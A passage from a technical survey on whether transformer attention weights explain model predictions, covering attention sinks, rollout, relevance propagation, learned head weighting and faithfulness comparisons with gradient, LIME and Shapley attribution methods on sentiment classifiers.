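In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how far this mixing goes. They passed 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through pre-trained BERT-base. For each position in each layer, they measured how strongly the vector responded to small changes in each input token, then converted the responses into shares. The median share of a position's own input token fell from 30.6 percent after the first layer to 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, a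 different token had the largest share at 30 percent of positions.

However, the original word can usually be recovered from the final vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to do this, and it identified 93 percent of input tokens correctly. With 58 tokens, an equal division would give each one 1.7 percent, so 10.7 percent is still a large share for one word. It is reasonable to label a late position with its original word, as long as the label is not taken as a full description of what the position contains.

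The same paper also proves that a head can often produce exactly the same output with different weights. In a simple case, three tokens have values that are single numbers, 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 1. So do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which rank the middle token last instead of first.

In BERT-base, each attention head gives every token a value vector of 64 numbers and outputs the attention-weighted sum of these vectors. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be linear combinations of others. A text of n tokens therefore has at least n − 65 independent ways to shift attention weight without changing the head's output or the weights' total of one. This guarantees none for the five-word Spielberg review and at least 114 for a text of 179 tokens. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights that nearly preserved a prediction, whereas these shifts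 preserve the head's output exactly.

Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the three-token example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which has the smallest sum of squares of any set that still gives an output of 1. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In BERT, the correction removed the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers.

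*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, a 2021 reply, objects that the proof does not account for how the head generates its weights. A head can only produce weights that its queries and keys allow, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. The reply finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly object that a trained model might never produce the adversarial weights. The reply's objection does not affect the evidence on mixing, which is the more serious problem for keyword selection because it concerns the weights the model actually computes.

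### Routes around attention

Leaving out some steps that rescale the vectors, a transformer layer updates position i in two stages:

z_i = x_i + a_i

x_i′ = z_i + F(z_i)

The vector a_i is the combined output of all the layer's heads, and F is the layer's small feed-forward network. The x_i in the first line is a residual connection, which copies the old vector into the new one regardless of the attention weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that most of BERT's heads gave little weight to the position they were updating. The residual connection still adds the vector at that position in full, so a map of those weights would understate how much a word matters to its own position.

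The last layer's weights from [CLS], which many keyword methods use, have the same gap. They cover only the final addition to the [CLS] vector, after eleven layers have already added information to it. If "good" reached [CLS] in layer 8, the residual connections can carry it to the classifier even when the last layer gives "good" no weight. In pre-trained BERT, the last layer's [CLS] weights are also very evenly spread. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even division among about 49 tokens.

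Attention weights also don't show what the feed-forward network does. This network can amplify or suppress the information the heads have collected, or respond to a combination such as "not" and "good" in a way that neither word would cause alone.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention even though they carry little meaning. Clark and colleagues found them in BERT using 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. This token occurs twice in a segment, so an even division would have given the two occurrences about 1/64 of the attention together. Heads in the early layers favoured [CLS], and those in the last layers favoured full stops and commas.

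Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to add. For example, one head in layer 8 links the direct object of a sentence to its verb, and for words other than nouns it mostly attends to [SEP]. They also computed how much BERT's training loss would respond to a change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the response was very small for weights on [SEP], which is consistent with these weights doing almost nothing. It is less likely that [SEP] gathers a summary of the segment for other heads to use, because the heads updating [SEP] should then draw on the whole text, and more than 90 percent of their attention went to [SEP] tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the [SEP] vectors are short, which explains how a head can give the token so much weight and still add so little.

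Generative language models usually have their sink at the first token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By that standard, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91 percent had one on random sequences of tokens, so the first token's meaning is unlikely to be the cause. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens.

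Gu and colleagues attribute attention sinks partly to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token holds information useful to that head. When they trained models of up to one billion parameters with a form of attention that drops this requirement, no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, a 2026 paper, makes a stronger claim in its title and bases it on tasks conditioned on a trigger.

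*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this attention serves to limit mixing between the other positions, and that larger models should need more of this protection. The share of heads giving the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B version and 78 percent in the 405B version. When Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start-of-text marker.

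Sinks also complicate deletion tests. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start marker always in first position. When they removed the marker at test time, the sink vanished and the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A leave-one-out score would therefore rank the marker as extremely important, although it carries no information about a text's content. Attention weights and deletion tests can thus both give a high score to a token that is useless as a keyword.

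### A keyword list with a sink in it

The table gives invented values for one attention head processing "Spielberg is a good director." in BERT's input format. The last column is the length of the vector each token adds.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| . | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| [CLS] | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
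| Spielberg | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.120 |
| good | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| director | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.060 |
| is | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 |

The top three "keywords" by attention weight are the separator, the full stop and [CLS]. Summing the weights over a whole corpus makes the ranking worse, because the separator and [CLS] occur in every review, favourable or not. Masking these tokens would not remove any shortcut.

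*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of attention leave out special tokens, but questions the practice because attention to these tokens may matter to the model's predictions. Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they tested heads for grammatical relations, and found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

Dropping the sinks from a keyword list makes it hard to compare scores between texts. Without the separator, the full stop and [CLS], the other five tokens share a total weight of 0.20. "Spielberg" has a weight of 0.06, or 0.30 of that total. In another review, the same head might give 0.98 of its attention to the sinks and 0.012 to "Spielberg". Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would give the name 0.60, twice its score in the first review, although its actual weight is only a fifth as large. The rescaled score is higher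 in the review where the head was nearly inactive. Leaving the weights unscaled avoids that error, but a word's total then depends partly on how much attention went to the sinks in each text.

Multiplying by vector length avoids the choice and puts the three content words first in the example. It probably favours rare words, given the link between rarity and length. That could help expose a director's name, but it could also fill the list with names that occur too rarely to affect accuracy. Most of the BERT measurements come from the pre-trained model, and fine-tuning for sentiment may change the sinks and the lengths.

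### Rollout and flow

A head's vector lengths correct only that head's scores. To trace a word through the whole network, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that combine the weights of all layers. The simpler one, attention rollout, has four steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in layer l to get Ā^(l), in which row i holds the weights that position i gives to the others.
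2. Mix in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection: Â^(l) = 0.5 Ā^(l) + 0.5 I.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer L down to the first: R = Â^(L) · … · Â^(2) · Â^(1).
4. Read the word scores from the [CLS] row of R.

*GMAR* (2025) uses A + I in the product instead of the half-and-half mixture. This change multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

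Suppose a two-layer network has three tokens, [CLS], "good" and "director". In the first layer, "director" attends only to "good", and the other two attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] attends only to "director". The last layer's weights give "director" a score of 1 and "good" a score of 0. Rollout leaves 0.5 with [CLS] and gives the other two tokens 0.25 each, because it traces half of what [CLS] took from the position of "director" back to "good".

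Attention flow treats the same weights, including the added residual weights, as the capacities of pipes between layers. A word's score is the most that could flow between [CLS] at the top and that word at the bottom, and each route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, both pipes between [CLS] and "good" have a capacity of 0.5, so "good" scores 0.5, whereas rollout multiplies the two weights and gives 0.25. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation for a text of n tokens grows with n² for rollout and n⁴ for flow, so a text four times as long takes 16 times as much computation with rollout and 256 times as much with flow. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

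Both methods keep the attention weights of every layer and some allowance for residual connections, but discard the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. The residual share of 0.5 is a convention, since the real balance depends on the lengths of the vectors. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) says that rollout assumes token identities combine linearly, but reports that the combined scores correlate better with gradient scores than raw attention does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout narrowly, as a description of how attention passes information along, without equating this with the exact evolution of the hidden vectors.

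Rollout also does not depend on the predicted class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It produces the same map for a given review whether we want to explain why the classifier considered "positive" or "negative".

Sinks are a worse problem for rollout than for a single layer. Suppose every position in a generative model gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in every layer. After mixing with the identity matrix, 0.4 of the score still on other tokens moves to the first token at each layer and stays there, because the first token can attend only to itself. After twelve layers, all the other tokens together keep 0.6¹², or about 0.2 percent. This may be one reason why rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema designed for encoder models such as BERT, transfers badly to generative models. *AtMan* adapted rollout to a question-answering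 dataset, where rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates the attention to each token.

### Adding gradients and relevance

Another family of repairs works backwards from the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score of the predicted class over the input. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to what they contributed, and Sarpong and Commey classify such methods by the conservation rule that governs the division. If the vectors of length 0.08 and 0.4 from the earlier example pointed in the same direction, the first token would get one sixth of the relevance and the second five sixths. Conserving the total does not guarantee a faithful result, since a rule can do so and still assign relevance to the wrong words.

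Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined this idea with gradients and rollout. For a chosen class, their method works as follows:

1. Propagate relevance back from the class score to every attention weight, which gives a matrix R for each head.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the same weights, ∇A.
3. Multiply the two entry by entry, replace negative products with zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix: Ā^(l) = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.
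4. Multiply these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, and read the [CLS] row.

The gradient makes the scores specific to one class and reduces the influence of heads that hardly affect it. It should also shrink the sinks, since Clark and colleagues found that BERT's gradients for attention to [SEP] were tiny, though they measured this on its pre-training task. Value vectors and feed-forward networks affect the scores indirectly, through both the gradient and the relevance. But the method discards evidence against the class, so the map for "positive" doesn't show which words lower that class's probability. It also still combines the layers with rollout's linear product. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method outperformed attention-only baselines on vision transformers and one text classification task.

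AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the rollout product with propagation rules for the operations inside attention, so relevance can pass through the values and also through the softmax to the queries and keys. Rules for the other parts of the layer carry relevance through the residual connections and feed-forward networks down to the input tokens. The method takes about as much computation as one gradient. It accounts for far more of the network than rollout does, but its accuracy depends on how well each rule approximates a nonlinear step. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes AttnLRP among the methods it compares, but uses it to score attention heads and feed-forward components rather than to rank words.

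### Learning how much each head counts

Rollout and simple averages treat all heads in a layer alike. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. When asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal, the model answered with three distances from a match report. One head in layer 19 had attended to exactly those three numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 had attended to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

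Their method, AT2, learns from deletions how far to rely on each head. If a_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to a piece of text s, summed over the tokens in s and averaged over the generated tokens, the score of s is

score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · a_lh(s)

Each head has one coefficient θ_lh, which makes 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues run the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, each time blocking all attention to a random selection of tokens, and record the probability of the model's original response. They then adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of those probabilities. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but new texts can then be scored without hiding any tokens.

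AT2 was tested with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising news and answering questions from documents. It was also tested on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to identify which intermediate thoughts had influenced the final answer. One measure was how much the response's log-probability fell when the five highest-scoring pieces of text were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both measures. It performed about as well as a method that runs many new deletions for every text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

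Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the target task, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas comparable deletion methods needed at least 32 runs per text. The useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models, so a fixed rule such as "use the last layer" would not suit all three.

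These results are the best evidence so far that attention weights contain a usable signal about influence, and that much of the failure of average attention comes from the averaging. Some of AT2's success follows from its design, because it is trained and tested on the same task, predicting the effects of deletions. Its scores are also additive, so it cannot represent two words that matter only together. A head's coefficient can correct for vectors that are generally short, but not for differences in vector length between tokens.

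Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 scores to filter passages in HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages and only two are relevant. They kept the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they selected passages by average attention or by 32 deletions per question. The gain came from removing distracting text at test time, on the same dataset that supplied the training examples for the coefficients. The experiments did not include sentiment classifiers, corpus-wide keyword lists or a move to a new domain, and all three models are small and have since been superseded.

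## Attention compared with other attribution methods

Besides attention, half a dozen attribution methods can score the words in a classifier's input. Attention weights require no extra computation, but this advantage matters little if another method ranks the words much better with a manageable amount of computation. Running attention and the other methods on the same models can show whether one does.

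### What each method computes

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the predicted class, x_i is the vector of token i, and ∇_i f is the gradient of the score with respect to that vector. The baseline b_i is a vector that stands for a missing token, often all zeros.

| Method | Score of token i | Cost for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | length of ∇_i f(x) | one gradient |
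| Input times gradient | x_i · ∇_i f(x) | one gradient |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) · average gradient between b and x | m gradients |
| DeepLIFT | (x_i − b_i) · multipliers that replace the gradient | about one gradient and one run on the baseline |
| Leave-one-out | f(x) − f(x without token i) | n + 1 runs |
| LIME | coefficient of token i in a fitted linear model | hundreds or thousands of runs |
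| Shapley value | average effect of adding token i to the others | up to 2ⁿ runs, fewer with sampling |

Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector gives a signed estimate of the token's contribution, which is exact for a linear model. But a network's score may have levelled off, so that the gradient is close to zero even for a token that matters. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at m points on a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

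IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_i f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

With enough points, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) used 50 points, which took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. DeepLIFT is designed to produce scores with the same sum in one backward pass. For a unit that computes g(z) and receives z₀ under the baseline input, DeepLIFT replaces the slope of g with the ratio (g(z) − g(z₀)) / (z − z₀).

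LIME makes many copies of the text, masks random tokens in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model w₀ + Σ w_i z_i to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Here z_i is 1 if token i is still present and 0 if it is masked. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that 1,000 copies gave better results than 100, and that 3,000 added little.

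Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. If v(S) is the model's score when only the tokens in the set S are present, token i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other tokens. A text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so practical versions, including the SHAP family, use sampling or other shortcuts.

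Attribution methods define importance differently, so they can give the same word different scores. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and the model's score is f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. Leave-one-out gives both words 0 because removing either one leaves the score at 1. The gradient is also 0 for both, because the function is flat when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. The Shapley value gives each word 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds to the score if it comes first and the 0 it adds if it comes second. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also give 0.5 each, as does LIME if the four versions of the review, with each word kept or removed, are weighted equally. Each result is correct under that method's definition of importance.

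The methods differ even more in computation than in scores. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues measured the computation for BERT on film reviews averaging 835 tokens in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). Leave-one-out took about 120 times as much computation as a gradient, LIME about 760 times and sampled Shapley values about 4,600 times. Scaled attention needs one gradient, so it takes only a little more computation than attention itself.

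### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of faithfulness that later studies adopted. Both start from a rationale r, the set of tokens that a method ranks highest. If p is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted, then

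comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing it reduces the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone nearly preserves that confidence.

Suppose a classifier gives "Spielberg is a good director" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without "good" the probability is 0.60, and with "good" alone it is 0.85. The rationale "good" has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If the probability is 0.85 without "Spielberg" and 0.55 with "Spielberg" alone, the rationale "Spielberg" has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.35. A method that ranks "good" first does better on both measures. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

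One study compared attention with the gradient, LIME and random scores in models that placed an LSTM and a single attention layer on top of BERT, or simpler word vectors where documents were very long. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven datasets. On film reviews the differences were moderate, with scores of 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for the gradient, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. On checking claims against a text, attention scored 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 of random scores, while LIME reached 0.212.

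LIME has an advantage in this test, which removes tokens, because it fits its scores to the model's outputs for texts with missing tokens. The gradient has no such advantage and still beat attention. The order was less consistent on sufficiency, where attention beat the gradient on five datasets. Attention also agreed best with human-marked evidence on five of the seven datasets, which suggests that its explanations were often more plausible than faithful.

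### Eighteen pairings and a random control

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, extended the comparison to new domains. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each of six sentiment datasets: the film-review datasets SST and IMDB, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model on new texts from its own dataset and, without retraining, on two other datasets, which gives 18 pairings, 12 of them out of domain. For every pairing, they scored tokens by attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and, as a control, at random.

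They rescaled both measures, using the probability p₀ that the model gives to the predicted class when the input is all zeros. Provided the probabilities fall between p₀ and p(x), their definitions reduce to

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p₀)

normalised sufficiency = (p(r alone) − p₀) / (p(x) − p₀)

Higher is now better for both measures. With p₀ = 0.50 in the Spielberg example, "good" has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.35/0.40 ≈ 0.88. The table gives their results for normalised comprehensiveness, averaged over masking the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

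| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
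| IMDB | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Music | Music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Music | Instruments | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Music | Pantry | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
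| Pantry | Pantry | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pantry | Music | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Instruments | Music | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Scaled attention has the highest score in all 18 rows and also leads every row on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, it exceeds the random control by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 for raw attention, 0.05 for integrated gradients, 0.04 for input times gradient and 0.02 for DeepLIFT. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which adds little computation, therefore matters far more in this comparison than the choice among the other four methods.

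Raw attention beats integrated gradients on comprehensiveness in eight pairings, ties in one and loses in nine. It does better on sufficiency, with 13 wins, one tie and four losses. But raw attention is much less dependable than integrated gradients. Its margin over the random control on comprehensiveness ranges from −0.05 to 0.16, while the margin for integrated gradients stays between 0.02 and 0.08. DeepLIFT is the least dependable, scoring at or below random in eight pairings.

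The quality of raw attention seems to depend more on the dataset used for fine-tuning than on the test domain. In the model trained on pantry reviews, raw attention beats the random control by at least 0.11 on all three test sets. In the model trained on musical instrument reviews, it equals the control on that domain and falls below the control on the other two. The results differ even though the models share a design and do the same kind of task, so a good result for raw attention in one classifier is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

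### Why faithfulness can appear to rise in a new domain

Many faithfulness scores rose in new domains, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected them to fall. For a model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random control also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT's margin over it stayed at 0.04. The scores rose because the model's predictions were more sensitive to missing words of any kind in the new domains, not because DeepLIFT was better at finding the important ones.

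The random control's comprehensiveness was higher out of domain than in domain in 10 of the 12 possible comparisons. One likely reason is that reviews from an unfamiliar source contain fewer cues the model has learned, so random masking is more likely to remove one that matters. The normalisation may add to the effect, because the same fall in probability gives a higher score when the model starts out less confident. For example, if p₀ is 0.50 and masking random words lowers the probability by 0.09, the score is 0.09/0.45, or 0.20, when the model starts at 0.95, and 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, when it starts at 0.80.

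Some increases remain after subtracting the control. When the model trained on SST was tested on IMDB, scaled attention's margin over the control grew from 0.20 to 0.31, but the classifier's F1 score fell from 90.1 to 84.3. Both can happen because an explanation can reflect a wrong prediction as faithfully as a right one. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats random scores there, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness.

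### Planted shortcuts with a known answer

Removal tests infer which tokens matter from the model's reaction to damaged text. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by planting shortcuts, so that they knew the right answer in advance. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take copies of real texts, insert invented tokens, and set each label according to those tokens alone. Add the copies to the original data, making it 20 percent larger.
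2. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should score close to 100 percent and the second about 50 percent, which shows that the first uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts reveals the label.
4. Check whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, which gave nine tests for BERT and nine for an LSTM. In the simplest, a single invented token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another invented token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The researchers measured precision as the share of a method's top one or two tokens that belonged to the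 shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine tests.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

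For BERT, the plain gradient norm was the best method by a wide margin and scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine tests. For the LSTM, the same method typically found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Input times gradient found every single-token shortcut, the easiest kind, in the LSTM, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 on a two-token shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues did not test raw or scaled attention, but they report that Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021 on how faithfully attention identifies words known to correlate with the label. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared raw attention with integrated gradients, using a zero baseline for the latter. Bastings and colleagues found that with this baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT as input times gradient in all nine tests, and the two methods never differ by more than 0.02 in the table of 18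 pairings. Raw attention therefore roughly tied with a weak version of integrated gradients. Chrysostomou and Aletras also left out the gradient norm, which did best on planted shortcuts in BERT.

A planted shortcut makes a much cleaner test than a natural one. When an invented token always determines the label, the model has little need for anything else, whereas a director's name is one weak clue among many. Madsen and colleagues call planted shortcuts the most valid of the existing tests, but caution that a model may behave very differently on texts without them. Bastings and colleagues give an example from an ordinary film review that suggests how hard natural cases can be. The gradient norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, input times gradient and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier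 relied on famous names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

### Masked inputs and retraining

Most removal tests replace tokens with BERT's mask symbol, which models don't normally see during fine-tuning. LIME also replaces tokens, so its accuracy can show whether the choice of symbol matters. On the short film reviews with a two-part planted shortcut, Bastings and colleagues measured LIME's precision at 0.88 with the symbol for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask symbol. They suggest that the mask symbol did worse because the model had not seen it during fine-tuning.

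A random control corrects for part of the distortion because it puts the same number of mask symbols into the text, but the masked texts are still not normal. Atanasova and colleagues masked increasing shares of the words in order of importance, then measured the area under the classifier's performance curve, where a lower area means a more faithful ranking. With BERT on tweets, input times gradient scored 37.0, compared with 56.5 for a random ranking. On long film reviews, no method clearly beat the random ranking's 49.3. The gradient norm came closest at 49.1, while leave-one-out scored 69.0. The film test is noisy, since it used only 199 reviews and results varied widely between training runs, but it shows that even the better methods can fail on ordinary sentiment data. Atanasova and colleagues did not include attention in their comparison.

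Madsen and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by retraining. They rank the tokens in every text, mask the top 10 percent, train a new model on the masked data, and repeat until everything is masked. A faithful ranking should make performance fall faster than random masking. They rank the remaining tokens again at each step because tokens can be redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked" until "great" is masked. If the tokens were ranked only once, a faithful ranking could still leave "liked" in place, which would keep the retrained model's accuracy high.

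They summarise each curve as a percentage, where 0 means no better than random and 100 means performance falls immediately to the level it has when everything is masked. The table gives the results for a recurrent model with an attention layer, the design Jain and Wallace used.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient norm | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
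| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Question answering, task 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| Question answering, task 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| Question answering, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest estimate on five of the eight datasets, although the confidence intervals often overlap. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful and that the best method depends on the task and the model. The results are less encouraging for extracting keywords from reviews, because attention did clearly worse than integrated gradients on SST and no better on IMDB.

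They also tested RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, but left out its attention because there is no single accepted way to turn the weights of many heads into word scores. On RoBERTa, integrated gradients had the highest estimates on both sentiment datasets (32.9 on SST and 35.1 on IMDB), but it scored −27.9 on the third question-answering task, where the gradient norm scored 34.0.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The score shows how much worse a type of model performs when certain words are missing from its data, so it cannot establish that the rankings are faithful to one particular classifier. Masking can leak label information too. If a method marks "bad" as evidence in negative reviews, the procedure masks "bad" there but may leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" indicates a positive review, which makes the ranking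 look less faithful than it is. The same leak could affect any procedure that uses labels to choose which words to mask in training.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to avoid retraining. Fine-tuning includes masked texts so that the model can handle masked inputs during the test, and a separate check detects masked inputs that still fall outside the training distribution. A ranking still counts as faithful only if masking its top tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones. In 2026, Madsen and colleagues built the same idea into the pre-training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns to restore masked tokens and to treat a masked position as missing information. Both approaches require control over training, so neither helps with a classifier that has already been trained.

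### Why the methods disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from unstated choices about how to represent an absent word. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common versions of the Shapley value. One replaces absent words with reference values regardless of the other words, while the other averages over the words likely to appear in that context. If "San" is missing from a sentence about San Francisco, the second version practically restores it from "Francisco", so adding "San" changes very little. The first version may substitute an unrelated word and change the prediction. The two versions agree in general only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence never are.

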